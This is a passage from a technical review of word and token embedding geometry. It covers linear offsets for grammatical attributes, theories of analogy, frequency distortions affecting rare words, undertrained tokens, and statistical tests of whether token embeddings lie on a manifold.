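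Shafaei-Bajestan and colleagues then sorted 11,749 of the nouns into 411 classes and predicted each plural by adding the average offset of its class to the singular. With the singular excluded from the candidates, the word nearest to the prediction was the correct plural for 79% of nouns, compared with 70% using a single average offset and 61% using no offset. The comparison slightly overstates the class method's advantage, because each noun's own offset is included in its class average and the smallest classes have only five members.

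When the singular was allowed as an answer, the class method got 42 nouns right and the single average got none. The average's score of zero is unsurprising because its vector has length 0.64. Adding it to the singular gives a point closer to the plural only if the two words are less than 1.28 apart, and the typical distance is 2.88.

A linear classifier recognised a noun's class from its offset 61% of the time, but this may overstate how distinct the clusters are, because the researchers tested it on the same nouns they had used to fit it. A similar classifier trained on the singular vectors also scored 61% on its training nouns, but only 32% on new ones.

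Class differences make it risky to estimate a "plural" direction from a few related nouns. The average offset of a class had a mean length of 1.2. If a component of length 0.64 is common to all nouns and the rest is at right angles to it, the rest has a length of about 1.0. A direction estimated from fruit alone would then reflect what is specific to fruit, and the noise in a small sample, more than the general difference between singular and plural.

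Over the whole vocabulary, variation among the nouns is probably a bigger obstacle to separation than variation among the offsets. If the singulars vary equally in all 300 dimensions, their scores along the average offset have a standard deviation of 3.3/√300 ≈ 0.19 and, over 14,699 nouns, a range of about 1.5. The average offset raises these scores by only 0.64, so singulars and plurals overlap and cannot be separated exactly along this direction. But a threshold halfway between the two means misclassifies only about 5% of the words, close to the error rate of Verwimp and colleagues' better probe for English number.

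By the same estimate, the offsets' components along this direction have a mean of 0.64 and a standard deviation of about 0.16, so nearly all of them are positive. These figures are only rough estimates, because real vectors vary more in some directions than in others and the clusters also add variation. The words closest to the average of all plural vectors are further evidence of a shared component, since 79% of them were plural nouns, with widely differing meanings.

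### Why co-occurrence counts produce offsets

The usual explanation is that words such as *he* and *dress* occur near *king* and *queen* in the same ratio as near *man* and *woman*. Lee notes that this explanation applies to very long vectors with one entry for every context word. It does not explain why the pattern should remain after training compresses those entries into 300 numbers.

Arora and colleagues, whose theory Lee summarises, closed the gap by modelling text as a random walk through the space, in which nearby words tend to occur together. They assumed that word vectors spread out about equally in all directions. Under these assumptions, the dot product of two word vectors approximates their pointwise mutual information (PMI),

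PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))],

which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* objects that an equal spread would make the main patterns in the PMI table equally strong, whereas in Wikipedia their strengths differ widely.

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, restate a theorem from their earlier work about when an analogy holds exactly. If word vectors reproduce the co-occurrence statistics without error, an analogy holds exactly if and only if the four vectors lie in one plane and a shifted form of PMI takes the same value within each pair and across the pairs. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, doubt that real words meet the first condition, because their offsets are far from parallel.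 The theorem also does not explain why ordinary text should satisfy either condition.

Allen and Hospedales proposed in 2019 that king − man + woman lands near *queen* because *king* and *woman* together have the same surrounding words as *man* and *queen* together. Fournier and Dunbar tested this on 100 million characters of Wikipedia. Only 16% of the word combinations that the theory requires ever occurred within a five-word window, yet vectors trained on the same text solved analogies about as well as usual. For the combinations that did occur, they ranked some 100 million possible word pairs by how well they matched. The pair that the theory predicts had a median rank of about 1.6 million for regular plurals and 2.5 million for verbs and their past tenses. These ranks are in the top few per cent, but far too low to single out one word.

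*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* models words as having yes-or-no attributes, each of which affects a word's neighbours independently of the others. The co-occurrence rate relative to chance is therefore a product with one factor for each attribute. For example, suppose two words occur together 1.2 times as often as chance if they agree in number and 0.8 times if they disagree, and the same factors apply to whether they are royal. Words that agree on both attributes have a rate of 1.44, words that agree on one have 0.96, and words that agree on neither have 0.64. The logarithms of these rates are equally spaced, at 0.36, −0.04 and −0.45. Going from agreement to disagreement in number therefore lowers the logarithm by the same amount whether or not the words agree on royalty.

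In the simplest version of the model, every combination of attributes exists as a word and both values of each attribute are equally common. The vectors that best fit the log table then have the form

v = c + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + …,

where each α is +1 or −1 and the u's are at right angles to one another. If α₁ stands for number, changing a singular to its plural always adds 2u₁, so the offset is constant. The other attributes contribute nothing to the score along u₁, so a single threshold separates all the plurals from all the singulars. With at least as many dimensions as attributes, this is the fully separable space that Hanselowski and Gurevych hoped for in 2019.

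According to the model, too many dimensions can do harm because the extra ones pick up weak patterns created by random errors in the log table. This happens once the number of dimensions approaches the square root of the vocabulary size divided by the standard deviation of the errors. For 50,000 words and a standard deviation of 1, that would be around 220 dimensions, though this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

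The model's most successful prediction on real text was that analogies would still work with missing data. Deleting every direct co-occurrence of the tested pairs from the Wikipedia counts hardly lowered the analogy scores. In the model, the analogies still work because thousands of other words also have the attribute.

Class-dependent plurals break the assumption of independence. The simplest case adds a term α₁α₂u′, where α₂ indicates whether the word names a fruit. The plural offset becomes 2u₁ + 2α₂u′, which differs between fruit and other words. But if u′ is at right angles to u₁, the scores along u₁ stay the same and the plurals remain exactly separable. The clusters of offsets are therefore evidence against the simplest model, but not against a flat boundary. Forms that can be either singular or plural, such as the Polish *schroniska*, are a more direct problem for such a boundary,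 and the model also leaves them out.

Some attributes, such as month and year, vary along a continuum instead of having two values. Karkada and colleagues studied words for such attributes and assumed that how often two of the words occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the distance between them along the continuum. Under this assumption, they proved that the main pattern in the vectors for the months is a circle. The step from January to February is then the exact opposite of the step from July to August, so "the following month" has no constant offset.

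A straight line across the circle can separate the summer months from the rest, but not the months with 31 days, which mostly alternate with shorter ones. The theory also predicts dimensions in which the months' coordinates oscillate faster over the year, and these could in principle separate the 31-day months. But the faster oscillations are smaller in amplitude, so an embedding with too few dimensions may leave them out.

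## Rare words and large vocabularies

Hanselowski and Gurevych found more wrong members in their categories when the vocabulary exceeded 50,000 words. Part of the increase comes from the larger number of words alone. If a boundary for the twelve months includes all of them and 0.1% of all other words, common or rare, it includes about 50 wrong words in a vocabulary of 50,000 and about 100 in a vocabulary of 100,000.

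| Vocabulary | Wrong members | Months as a share of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50 | 19% |
| 400,000 | 400 | 2.9% |
| 3 million | 3,000 | 0.4% |

The boundary and the quality of the vectors are the same in all three rows.

Raising the threshold excludes more wrong members but also more right ones. Suppose months score 6 on average and other words 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. To admit an average of one wrong member, the threshold must be about 4.1 for 50,000 words and 5.0 for 3 million. The lower threshold misses 3% of months and the higher one about 15%. A larger vocabulary can therefore increase both kinds of error even if the vectors are no worse.

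A real decline would show up as a higher error rate among rare words, for example 0.3% instead of 0.1%. The two effects are easy to confuse because large vocabularies consist mostly of rare words. Wilson and Schakel counted about 2 million distinct words in 482 million words of Wikipedia text, and nearly half of them occurred only once. The 50,000 most common words each occurred at least 256 times, but a vocabulary of 400,000 would have to include words that occurred only eight times.

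### Strange neighbours

*FRAGE* (Gong, He and colleagues, 2018) examined rare words in Google's word2vec vectors and in the token embeddings of an English-German translation model. It classed the most common 20% of each vocabulary as popular and the rest as rare. More than 90% of the nearest neighbours of rare words were also rare (the paper's introduction gives 85%). Neighbours picked at random would be rare 80% of the time, so both figures are less striking than they sound.

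The neighbours themselves are better evidence. The words nearest to *Peking* included *quickest*, *multicellular* and *epigenetic*, while *Beijing* ranked 30,938th. The paper attributes this example to word2vec, but it almost certainly comes from the translation model, because another of the neighbours is the German word *Diktatoren*. That model's vocabulary has about 37,000 entries, so a word at a random distance would rank around 18,500th on average. *Beijing*, a popular word, ranks far below that as a neighbour of *Peking*, a rare one, which suggests that popular and rare words are in different parts of the space.

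Grammatical pairs were also far apart. *Citizen* was the 771st neighbour of *citizens*, and *accepted* was the 21,109th neighbour of *accepts*. The offset between a singular and its plural in such a space must therefore contain much besides grammatical number. These are only a few examples, and Gong and colleagues did not count how often rare words fall on the wrong side of a boundary.

### Frequency without meaning

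Rare words also differ from common ones in meaning, which could explain some of the distance between them. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, ruled this out by training skip-gram, GloVe and fastText on the English Wikipedia, and then on a copy with all 1.2 billion words in random order. In the shuffled text, every word has the same mixture of neighbours apart from chance, so the similarity of two words should not depend on how often they occur.

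The similarity between word vectors depended on word frequency in all 78 combinations of method and settings. Words with more than about 10,000 occurrences had especially similar vectors, and in skip-gram the two directions of greatest variation followed frequency closely. The experiment left out words with fewer than 100 occurrences, so it shows a distortion among fairly well-trained words but provides little evidence about the rarest.

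A word's frequency can also affect the direction of its vector. Wilson and Schakel made artificial variants of *the*, each about half as common as the one before, and the vector's direction changed steadily from the most common variant to the rarest.

A shift like this can move a flat boundary. Valentini and colleagues rated how female or male a word x is by computing

cos(x, she) − cos(x, he).

If all vectors have length 1, this rating equals x·(she − he), so the words with positive ratings lie in a half-space. The researchers then randomly deleted sentences containing *he* until the word occurred 10,000 times instead of nearly 12 million. In GloVe, this made *war*, *battle* and *art* rate as more female than *hostess*, even though *he* still appeared in the same kinds of sentence.

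Even so, a systematic shift does not necessarily make an attribute inseparable. Suppose the first coordinate measures how month-like a word is and the second how frequent it is. *June* is at (3, 3), *work* is at (1, 4), and *Thermidor*, a month in the French Revolutionary calendar, is at (3, 0). With *June* as the only example, the direction is (1, 1), and the scores are 6 for *June*, 5 for *work* and 3 for *Thermidor*, so any threshold that includes *Thermidor* also includes *work*. A vertical line at 2 separates both months from *work* because it ignores frequency. A classifier can learn to ignore frequency if its training words include common and rare examples of both classes, but the root method cannot, because it only averages a few common examples.

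### How a rare word gets its vector

Random errors are harder to correct than a shift that affects all rare words alike. They arise because most words are rare. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. In Wilson and Schakel's corpus, *the* occurs 38 million times, while 96% of distinct words occur fewer than 128 times.

The vector of a rare word gets few corrections during training because the word seldom occurs. *Optimal Embedding Learning Rate in LLMs* (Hayou and Liu, 2025) analyses a simplified language model with only an input table and an output table. In that model, the average gradient for a token's input vector, which determines how training corrects it, is proportional to the token's share of the text. Gong and colleagues found that in their own models, the vectors of popular words moved about twice as far during training as those of rare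 words. All vectors start near the origin, so those of rare words tend to stay near it.

The few contexts that a rare word does have may also be unrepresentative. Suppose that 30% of the occurrences of a plural noun have a word like *these* or *many* nearby, compared with 10% for a singular noun. After 100 occurrences, a rule that calls a noun plural if it has at least 20 such neighbours makes mistakes on fewer than 1% of nouns of either kind. After five occurrences, the best one can do is look for at least one such neighbour, which misses 17% of plurals and wrongly includes 41% of singulars. No training method or choice of boundary can recover information that the text did not supply. (Rare senses of common words suffer from the same shortage.)

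The number of occurrences a word needs for its vector to have a consistent direction depends on how varied its contexts are. Wilson and Schakel inserted a meaningless word, VOID, at random throughout their corpus and again split it into variants of decreasing frequency. Variants with more than about 38,000 occurrences had similar directions, while those with fewer than about 19,000 were nearly at right angles to one another, as random vectors would be. A word with a narrow range of contexts needs far fewer occurrences.

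Papadimitriou and Prince tracked the same process in Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, using 339 saved checkpoints. They took the 1,000 most common words in groups of 100 and compared the distances within each group at the start and end of training. Only the 100 most common words had lost all trace of their random starting positions. The other groups kept a small correlation with them, even though the thousandth most common word in English is not rare. Rare words probably keep a stronger correlation.

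A single occurrence moved the vectors of less common words further than those of the most common ones. One likely reason is that language models generally use the optimiser Adam to turn gradients into corrections. Adam scales each correction according to the size of recent gradients, which partly makes up for small average gradients.

The embeddings of rare words also keep moving for longer during training. In Pythia, the word pairs that drew closest together between step 20,000 and step 142,000 were mostly technical nouns and their plurals, such as *neutrino* and *neutrinos* or *polynomial* and *polynomials*. Papadimitriou and Prince suggest that this happens as the model learns what the words mean, since both forms mean nearly the same thing. This closeness should help nearest-neighbour search, but a boundary between singular and plural needs the two forms on opposite sides, and whether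 they are cannot be determined from distance alone.

In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026), Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues measured how far each token's vector strayed from its own average position over the later checkpoints. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, rare tokens strayed further, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and the logarithm of frequency. This is compatible with Gong and colleagues' finding that popular words move further, because a common word moves far from its starting point early in training and then settles, while a rare word is still moving late in training. A rare word close to a boundary could therefore be wrongly included in a region at one checkpoint and not at the next. The pattern was much weaker in two EuroBERT models, where the correlations were about −0.2 and 0.1. Bernas and colleagues suggest that this is because EuroBERT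 predicts masked words instead of the next word, and because its developers balanced the languages in its training data.

### Long vectors and short ones

Hanselowski and Gurevych's rule depends on vector length, so it matters whether rare words have long or short vectors, and published results conflict. Gong and colleagues found rare words near the origin. The theory of Arora and colleagues, as restated in *On the Curious Case of ℓ2 norm of Sense Embeddings* (2022), predicts that a vector's squared length increases linearly with the logarithm of the word's frequency. But Oyama and colleagues showed that in skip-gram, the long vectors belong to informative words, which are seldom the most common.

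Wilson and Schakel's controlled experiments explain much of the conflict. More occurrences lengthened a word's vector, and more random contexts shortened it. In real text, common words tend to have both more occurrences and more varied contexts, so the two effects oppose each other. In a corpus of physics abstracts, Schakel and Wilson found that vector length rose with frequency up to about 30 occurrences and then fell. The turning point is probably different in other corpora.

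The training method also affects which words get long vectors. *Zipfian Whitening* (2024) distinguishes models that in effect treat all words as equally likely from models that use their real frequencies. Uninformative words like *the* get long vectors in the first type, which includes the random-walk theory, while informative words get them in the second.

This suggests that the root method misses some members among the rarest words, whose vectors are short, and wrongly includes some words just common enough to have long vectors. Expanding the vocabulary from 11,000 words to 3 million adds words of both kinds. Normalising the vectors would remove the effect of length, but it would also scale up the vectors of barely trained words, which are short and mostly noise, to the same length as the rest.

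Contextual vectors, which differ from sentence to sentence, add another complication. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) lists one study of BERT in which average length rose with frequency and another in which length fell. Both can be right if they measure different things, because

mean squared length = squared length of the mean vector + variance.

If a common word's vectors spread out more, the first quantity can rise while the length of the mean vector falls.

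*Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) reports that the vectors of common words are more spread out than those of rare words, which makes rare words easier to recognise. The researchers trained linear classifiers to tell which of 1,000 words a BERT vector came from, using a single example of each word. The error rate was 3% for words that had occurred between 100 and 1,000 times in BERT's training data, and 40% for words with more than 10 million occurrences. Some of this difference arises because frequent words tend to have more meanings. However, a word can be easy to recognise even if its vector doesn't encode its attributes. A vector of random noise, for example, can be very easy to tell apart from others but contain no information about number or tense.

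### Facts that appear together often

The clearest link between frequency and linearity in language models concerns facts. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, examined relations such as a country and its largest city or a musician and their instrument. For each relation they estimated a matrix W and a vector b from eight examples, so that

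o ≈ Ws + b,

where s is the model's internal vector for the subject (*Miles Davis*) and o the vector from which it predicts the object (*trumpet*). If W left every vector unchanged, this would be the constant offset of the analogy test. A general matrix can also rotate and stretch, so it is a looser kind of linearity.

To test the map, they used it to edit a subject's vector and checked whether the model then gave another subject's answer, for instance that Miles Davis plays the guitar. The success rate of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often a relation's subjects and objects occurred in the same stretch of training text. The correlation was weaker with the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59), which suggests that occurring together matters more than occurring often.

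Edits had a mean success rate above 90% once the average number of co-occurrences exceeded about 1,000 for OLMo 7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo 1B. It made no difference whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in training. The smaller OLMo needed about four times as many co-occurrences as the larger one, so greater model size may partly make up for rarity, though three models are too few to be sure.

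A model can encode facts that this kind of map fails to capture. OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but edits using the map worked only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations occurred together about 21 times on average in the training data. This is one of only two clear cases among 24 relations, and both relations are low in frequency. Hanselowski and Gurevych suspected something similar of word attributes, that the information is present but not in a linear form.

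The study is observational, and relations with many co-occurrences, such as those about countries, may also be simpler in other ways. It mainly compares relations with each other, so it does not show that the rare pairs within a common relation depart from the map. It also does not test attributes like plural, which have no second word that has to occur nearby.

### Tokens that training hardly touches

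Some tokens are in a language model's vocabulary but almost never in its training text. This happens because developers usually build the tokeniser first, often from a different collection of text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents automatic ways to find such undertrained tokens. The title refers to *SolidGoldMagikarp*, a Reddit username that had its own token in GPT-2's vocabulary and caused bizarre behaviour when it appeared in a prompt.

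One detection method compares each token's vector with those of tokens that never occurred in training. *MUTANT* (2025) describes an experiment that added dummy tokens to the vocabulary for this purpose. After training, their vectors were averaged and the nearest real tokens were found. The method assumes that unused tokens end up close together. If they do, a flat boundary will tend to include or exclude the whole group at once, so the number of wrong members could jump by thousands when the boundary moves slightly. The cluster would also be a natural place to look for an irregular region.

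*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) presents a score that researchers can compute from a model's weights without running the model. In a Qwen model, about 6,000 of 151,936 tokens (3.87%) scored more than two standard deviations below the mean, and the paper suggests that the model effectively does not use them. However, in a normal distribution 2.3% of tokens would score that low however well they were trained. The individual tokens are more convincing evidence. In GPT-OSS-120B, the lowest scorers were reserved entries that stand for no text, and not far above them was a cluster of Chinese gambling and lottery spam. In Gemma 2 2B, the lowest scorers were mostly single characters and control codes, which look more like redundant entries than badly trained words.

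### Larger vocabularies in language models

Developers have nevertheless kept enlarging vocabularies, because models with larger ones perform better overall. Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, trained models that differed only in vocabulary size, from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens, and measured their loss for each word. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct word, so lower is better. When a tokeniser split a word into pieces, Kim added up their losses.

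| Model | Commonest 2,500 words: 24,000 tokens | 196,000 tokens | Rarest 20,000 words: 24,000 tokens | 196,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million parameters | 4.07 | 3.98 | 11.18 | 13.40 |
| 85 million, more text | 3.85 | 3.74 | 10.20 | 11.79 |
| 450 million | 3.77 | 3.68 | 9.69 | 12.76 |

Enlarging the vocabulary made predictions slightly better for common words and much worse for rare ones. In the first row, the typical probability of the correct rare word fell by a factor of about nine. The overall loss still improved, because the 2,500 most common words make up about three quarters of the text.

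A tokenizer with a small vocabulary splits most rare words into pieces that also occur in other words, so each piece gets plenty of training. A larger vocabulary gives more rare words their own tokens, but each of these tokens appears only a handful of times in training. With 24,000 tokens, nearly all of the 2,500 most common words already had their own token, so almost all the tokens Kim added were rare.

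Making the model larger without changing its vocabulary had no such drawback. Between the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter Pythia models, the loss fell from 3.01 to 2.55 for common words and from 4.99 to 4.93 for rare words. The rare words in this comparison each occur at least 10,000 times in a trillion words of web text, so they are not extremely rare. All these figures measure how well a model predicts a word, and a model could predict *neutrinos* badly while still representing it clearly as a plural.

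### Trying to repair rare words

The most direct remedy is to remove information about word frequency from the vectors. Gong and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish common words from rare ones by their vectors, and trained the vectors to do their normal task while making this distinction harder. They tested the vectors on lists of word pairs that people had rated for similarity, measuring the rank correlation (times 100) between the ratings and the cosines of the paired words' vectors.

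| Test words | Skip-gram | With frequency removal |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 52.7 | 58.1 |
| WordSim-353 | 66.7 | 69.4 |
| RG65 | 75.6 | 78.8 |

Rare words gained the most but still had the lowest score. In the translation model, *citizen* rose from 771st to second among the neighbours of *citizens*, and *accepted* rose from 21,109th to 26th among those of *accepts*. Removing frequency can correct a shift that affects rare words as a group, but not the errors that arise when a word appears only five times in the training data. Most plurals are rarer than their singulars, so removing everything related to frequency might also remove some information about grammatical number. One could check this by training a classifier for grammatical number on the vectors before and after frequency is removed, and counting its errors separately for common and rare words.

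Giving rare words more weight in training, an alternative to frequency removal, made translation worse. When Gong and colleagues weighted each word's loss by the reciprocal of its frequency, the English-German model's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, fell from 27.3 to 26.0. Frequency removal instead raised it from 27.3 to 28.4. Extra weight increases the influence of a rare word's few examples but doesn't make them more representative. Weight decay, which keeps all vectors short, also lowered the score, to 26.8.

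FastText uses information from common words to represent rare words that share their letter sequences, and in Orzechowska and Baayen's Polish tests it did better than word2vec on every grammatical attribute. It does not remove the distortion caused by word frequency, which Valentini and colleagues found in all 36 fastText settings they tried. It also helps only where spelling marks the attribute. The final *s* in *neutrinos* marks the plural, but nothing in the spelling of *mice* does, and the final *s* in *lens* could wrongly suggest a plural.

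Changes to the optimiser have so far aimed at overall performance. According to Hayou and Liu, an earlier theory sets the learning rate of the token embeddings too high relative to that of the other layers, because it ignores the size of the vocabulary. In the earlier theory, the ratio of the embedding learning rate to that of the other layers grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, d, while in theirs it grows with √d. Going from 256 to 4,096 dimensions would raise the ratio fourfold instead of sixteenfold. A model with a billion parameters trained better under the new rule, but the rule sets a single learning rate for the whole embedding table, with no special treatment of rare tokens.

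Vocabulary designers can also avoid creating so many rare tokens. In the *MUTANT* experiment, two tokenisers shared the first 90% of their vocabulary. One filled the rest with more words and word pieces, while the other used frequent sequences of several words and had far fewer undertrained tokens. For existing models, *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes splitting the text around a faulty token differently. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the token's vector remains in the table, and a researcher who fits a boundary to the whole vocabulary must still account for it.

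## Measuring irregular regions

Scarce training data and frequency shifts can explain many errors with rare words without irregular regions. Hanselowski and Gurevych inferred such regions from the errors, so the irregularity can't explain the errors unless someone measures it separately. Researchers have since measured irregularity with geometric tools that use only the distances between vectors, not word categories. "Irregularity" has a much narrower meaning in this later work than it had in 2019.

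### Manifolds, singularities and local dimension

A manifold is a space that, close enough to any of its points, looks like ordinary flat space with a fixed number of dimensions. A circle is a one-dimensional manifold, and the surface of a ball is a two-dimensional one. A figure eight is not a manifold, because its crossing looks like an X rather than a line at any magnification. Such a point is called a singularity. The point where a wire meets a metal sheet is also a singularity, because the dimension changes there from one to two. If the manifold must also be smooth, sharp points (cusps) count as singularities too. According to the manifold hypothesis, real data such as word vectors lie on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

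Counting neighbours gives an estimate of the local dimension. If points are spread evenly over a d-dimensional manifold, the number N within a small distance r of a given point grows in proportion to r^d, so

log N = d log r + constant.

On a plot with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line whose slope is the local dimension. The slope between radii r₁ and r₂ is log(N₂/N₁)/log(r₂/r₁). Suppose a long, flat strip is 2 units wide and has 100 points per unit of area. The counts around a point on its centre line are as follows.

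| Radius | Points within it | Slope since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79 | |
| 1 | 314 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 3,993 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 7,997 | 1.0 |

The strip is two-dimensional at small radii but behaves like a line at larger radii, where its width hardly matters. Local dimension therefore depends on the scale of measurement, and a change in slope does not necessarily indicate a singularity.

### Words with several meanings

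Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius (2020), in *Topology of Word Embeddings*, argue that words with several meanings must cause singularities. The vector for *mole* should be close to words for spies and to words for skin blemishes, although spies and blemishes are unrelated. They imagine a space of meanings that is a perfect manifold. A language then glues together the points for the different meanings of each word, which produces a "pinched" manifold. Removing a glued point splits its surroundings into one piece for each meaning, so counting the pieces should give the number of meanings.

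Hanselowski and Gurevych thought instead that metaphor and vagueness spread a word's meanings over a continuum. If so, there would be no separate pieces to count.

To test their idea, Jakubowski and colleagues trained fastText vectors on 65 million words of text. For each word, they found the nearest neighbours and recorded only the direction from the word to each one. They let a ball grow around each direction and noted the radii at which separate clusters of balls merged. The sum of these radii is the word's score. They compared the scores with two counts of word meanings, one from human labels for 100 words and one from WordNet for 62,049 words.

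| Neighbours used | Correlation with human labels (100 words) | Correlation with WordNet (62,049 words) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.001 | 0.122 |
| 50 | 0.424 | 0.085 |
| 100 | 0.333 | 0.055 |

A correlation of 0.424 accounts for 18% of the variation in scores, and one of 0.085 for less than 1%. Jakubowski and colleagues point out that WordNet makes very fine distinctions and that their corpus was designed for the 100 test words. Still, using ten neighbours gave the best result with WordNet but no correlation with the human labels. The score had almost no correlation with word frequency (−0.006 with 50 neighbours), so it does not simply measure how common a word is.

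The score may also fail to count clusters, because it is proportional to the total length of the shortest network of links that connects all the directions. If 50 directions are all at right angles, the network has 49 links of length 1.41, or 69 in total. If they form two tight bundles on opposite sides, with links of 0.5 inside each bundle, the total is only about 26. A word with two clear groups of neighbours would score much lower than a word whose neighbours are scattered. The score mainly measures scatter, which a high local dimension also produces without any singularity.

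Jakubowski and colleagues also clustered each word's neighbours and used the clusters to sort 8,915 passages by the meaning of the test word. Their best version ranked second among the methods they compared, by the product of two standard scores. It used 5,000 neighbours per word, about 4% of the vocabulary. This is good evidence that ambiguous words have different kinds of neighbours, but it doesn't show that those words are at singularities, because a singularity concerns only a word's immediate surroundings and 5,000 neighbours extend far beyond them.

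### Three tests for token embeddings

In early work on language models, *The structure of the token space for large language models* (Robinson, Dey and Sweet, 2024) estimated the dimension and curvature around tokens in three open models and concluded, without a formal test, that the tokens do not lie on a manifold. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) then introduced a statistical test for each token, based on its count of neighbours.

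Such a test needs a limit on curvature, because a smooth curve that twists enough can pass through any finite set of points. Robinson and colleagues set the limit with the "reach", the largest distance from a surface within which every point has just one closest point on the surface. A circle of radius 5 has a reach of 5, since its centre is equally close to every point on the circle. Tighter bends give a smaller reach. The tests consider only radii below the assumed reach.

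In the first test, they reject the manifold hypothesis at a token if the slope of its neighbour count changes significantly at some radius. The strip in the table above would fail this test even though it is not irregular. The other two tests therefore allow for strips and similar shapes in higher dimensions, which Robinson and colleagues call fibre bundles. A fibre bundle consists of a base (the strip's length) with an identical fibre (its width) attached at every point. The base might represent meaning and the fibre noise. Robinson and colleagues proved that, below the reach, the slope in a fibre bundle can only fall as the radius grows, as it does from 2 to 1 in the strip. They therefore reject the fibre bundle hypothesis if the slope rises, and they use one test for a rise at a smaller radius and the other for a rise at a larger one.

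Three GPT-2 tokens illustrate the method. The count for *#* follows a straight line with a slope of about 53, so increasing the radius by 5% multiplies the number of neighbours by 13. The slope for *¢* changes at a distance of about 3.9, which conflicts with the manifold hypothesis. The slope for *$* changes at 3.8 and then rises at 4.0, which conflicts with the fibre bundle hypothesis as well. None of these changes was significant at the threshold Robinson and colleagues used for the full vocabularies (p < 0.001).

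| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Share of tokens | Fibre bundle rejected (smaller, larger radius) | Median dimension (smaller, larger radius) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 0.14% | 12, 7 | 389, 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0.10% | 0, 1 | 4,096, 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 0.12% | 1, 2 | 48, 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0.11% | 0, 0 | 108, 5 |

Robinson and colleagues also argue more broadly that no model's tokens can form a single manifold, because the local dimension varies so much. In Mistral, the middle half of the estimates at the smaller radius runs from 9 to 220. But the large estimates are hard to interpret. With a slope of 389, the number of tokens within the radius would go from one to all 50,257 within a 3% increase in radius. In Llemma, at least half of the estimates are exactly 4,096, the number of dimensions in the whole space, which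 looks more like a ceiling on the estimate than a measurement. Random vectors also have very high local dimensions, so the variation may partly reflect how much training each token received.

### Which tokens fail

The rejected tokens are varied. GPT-2's list includes *chemist*, *laughable*, *Disney*, *playground* and fragments such as *aunder* and *uddled*. Llemma's includes *clojure* (a programming language), *though*, *Leopold* and *victory*, while Mistral's includes *ember*, *monitor*, *rise* and several Chinese characters. Pythia's includes *psychotic*, *Hebrew*, *1990* and bits of markup.

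Robinson and colleagues' lists of irregular tokens contradict their descriptions of them. They say that the irregular tokens in GPT-2 can only appear at the beginning of words, but only about two thirds of the GPT-2 entries have the label "must start a word". They also say that those in Pythia are nearly all fragments or meaningless short sequences, but more than half of the 54 tokens have the same label, many of them complete words such as *reasonable* and *chairman*. Papadimitriou and Prince counted a similar share of Pythia's whole vocabulary, 55%, as words or beginnings of words, so by this measure the irregular tokens look like a random sample of the vocabulary.

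Robinson and colleagues, citing Jakubowski and colleagues, suggest that one cause of irregularity is tokens having several meanings. Among the tokens that violate the fibre bundle hypothesis, *affect*, *monitor* and *wins* can each be a noun or a verb, and *aunder* completes *launder*, which can apply to clothes or money. But many English words can be both nouns and verbs, and the same list contains *Malaysian*, *Thankfully* and *nuance*, which are less obviously ambiguous. Without a comparison with other tokens, these examples are weak evidence. Robinson and colleagues also cite more frequent rejections at the larger radius as support, but their table shows 13 rejections at the smaller radius and 10 at the larger.

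Llemma and Mistral provide a better check because they have identical sets of tokens. If the irregularities came from the language, many of the same tokens should fail in both models, yet no English word or fragment appears on both lists. Robinson and colleagues take this as a sign that each model's training produces its own irregularities. The lack of overlap would also occur if many of the rejections were false alarms.

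### How many rejections are real

At a threshold of 0.001, about one test in a thousand gives a false alarm. The four vocabularies contain 164,543 tokens in total, so one test per token would give about 165 rejections by chance, and the actual number is 195. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing. If that correction covers the whole vocabulary, nearly all the rejections should be real, but if it covers only the different radii at each token, most of them could be false alarms. The rejection rates are close to 0.1% in all four models, as one would expect if the correction covers only the radii.

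Seven tokens have p-values below one in a million, small enough to be surprising even among 50,000 tokens. They are *Xan* and *chemist* in GPT-2, *clojure*, *agu* and a Cyrillic token in Llemma, *CV* in Mistral, and *psychotic* in Pythia. If the p-values are sound, the regions around these tokens violate the assumptions.

Robinson and colleagues estimated the reach from neighbour counts for a random sample of tokens. They acknowledge that if the true reach is smaller than they assumed, a rejection may only mean that the surface bends sharply, not that it has a singularity. Better estimates are hard to get. In *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, Koulakis and Seibold say that the geometry of real datasets can only be estimated coarsely, and they propose a benchmark for studying it.

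Uneven density can have the same effect on a flat surface. Suppose a token lies in a plane with 100 points per unit of area within a distance of 1 from the token, and 400 beyond that. There are 314 points within a radius of 1 and 4,084 within a radius of 2, so the slope rises from 2 to 3.7. With enough points, this could count against the fibre bundle hypothesis, even though the plane has no singularity or curvature. Words are not spread evenly, so a small group of related words next to a much larger group might look irregular for this reason alone.

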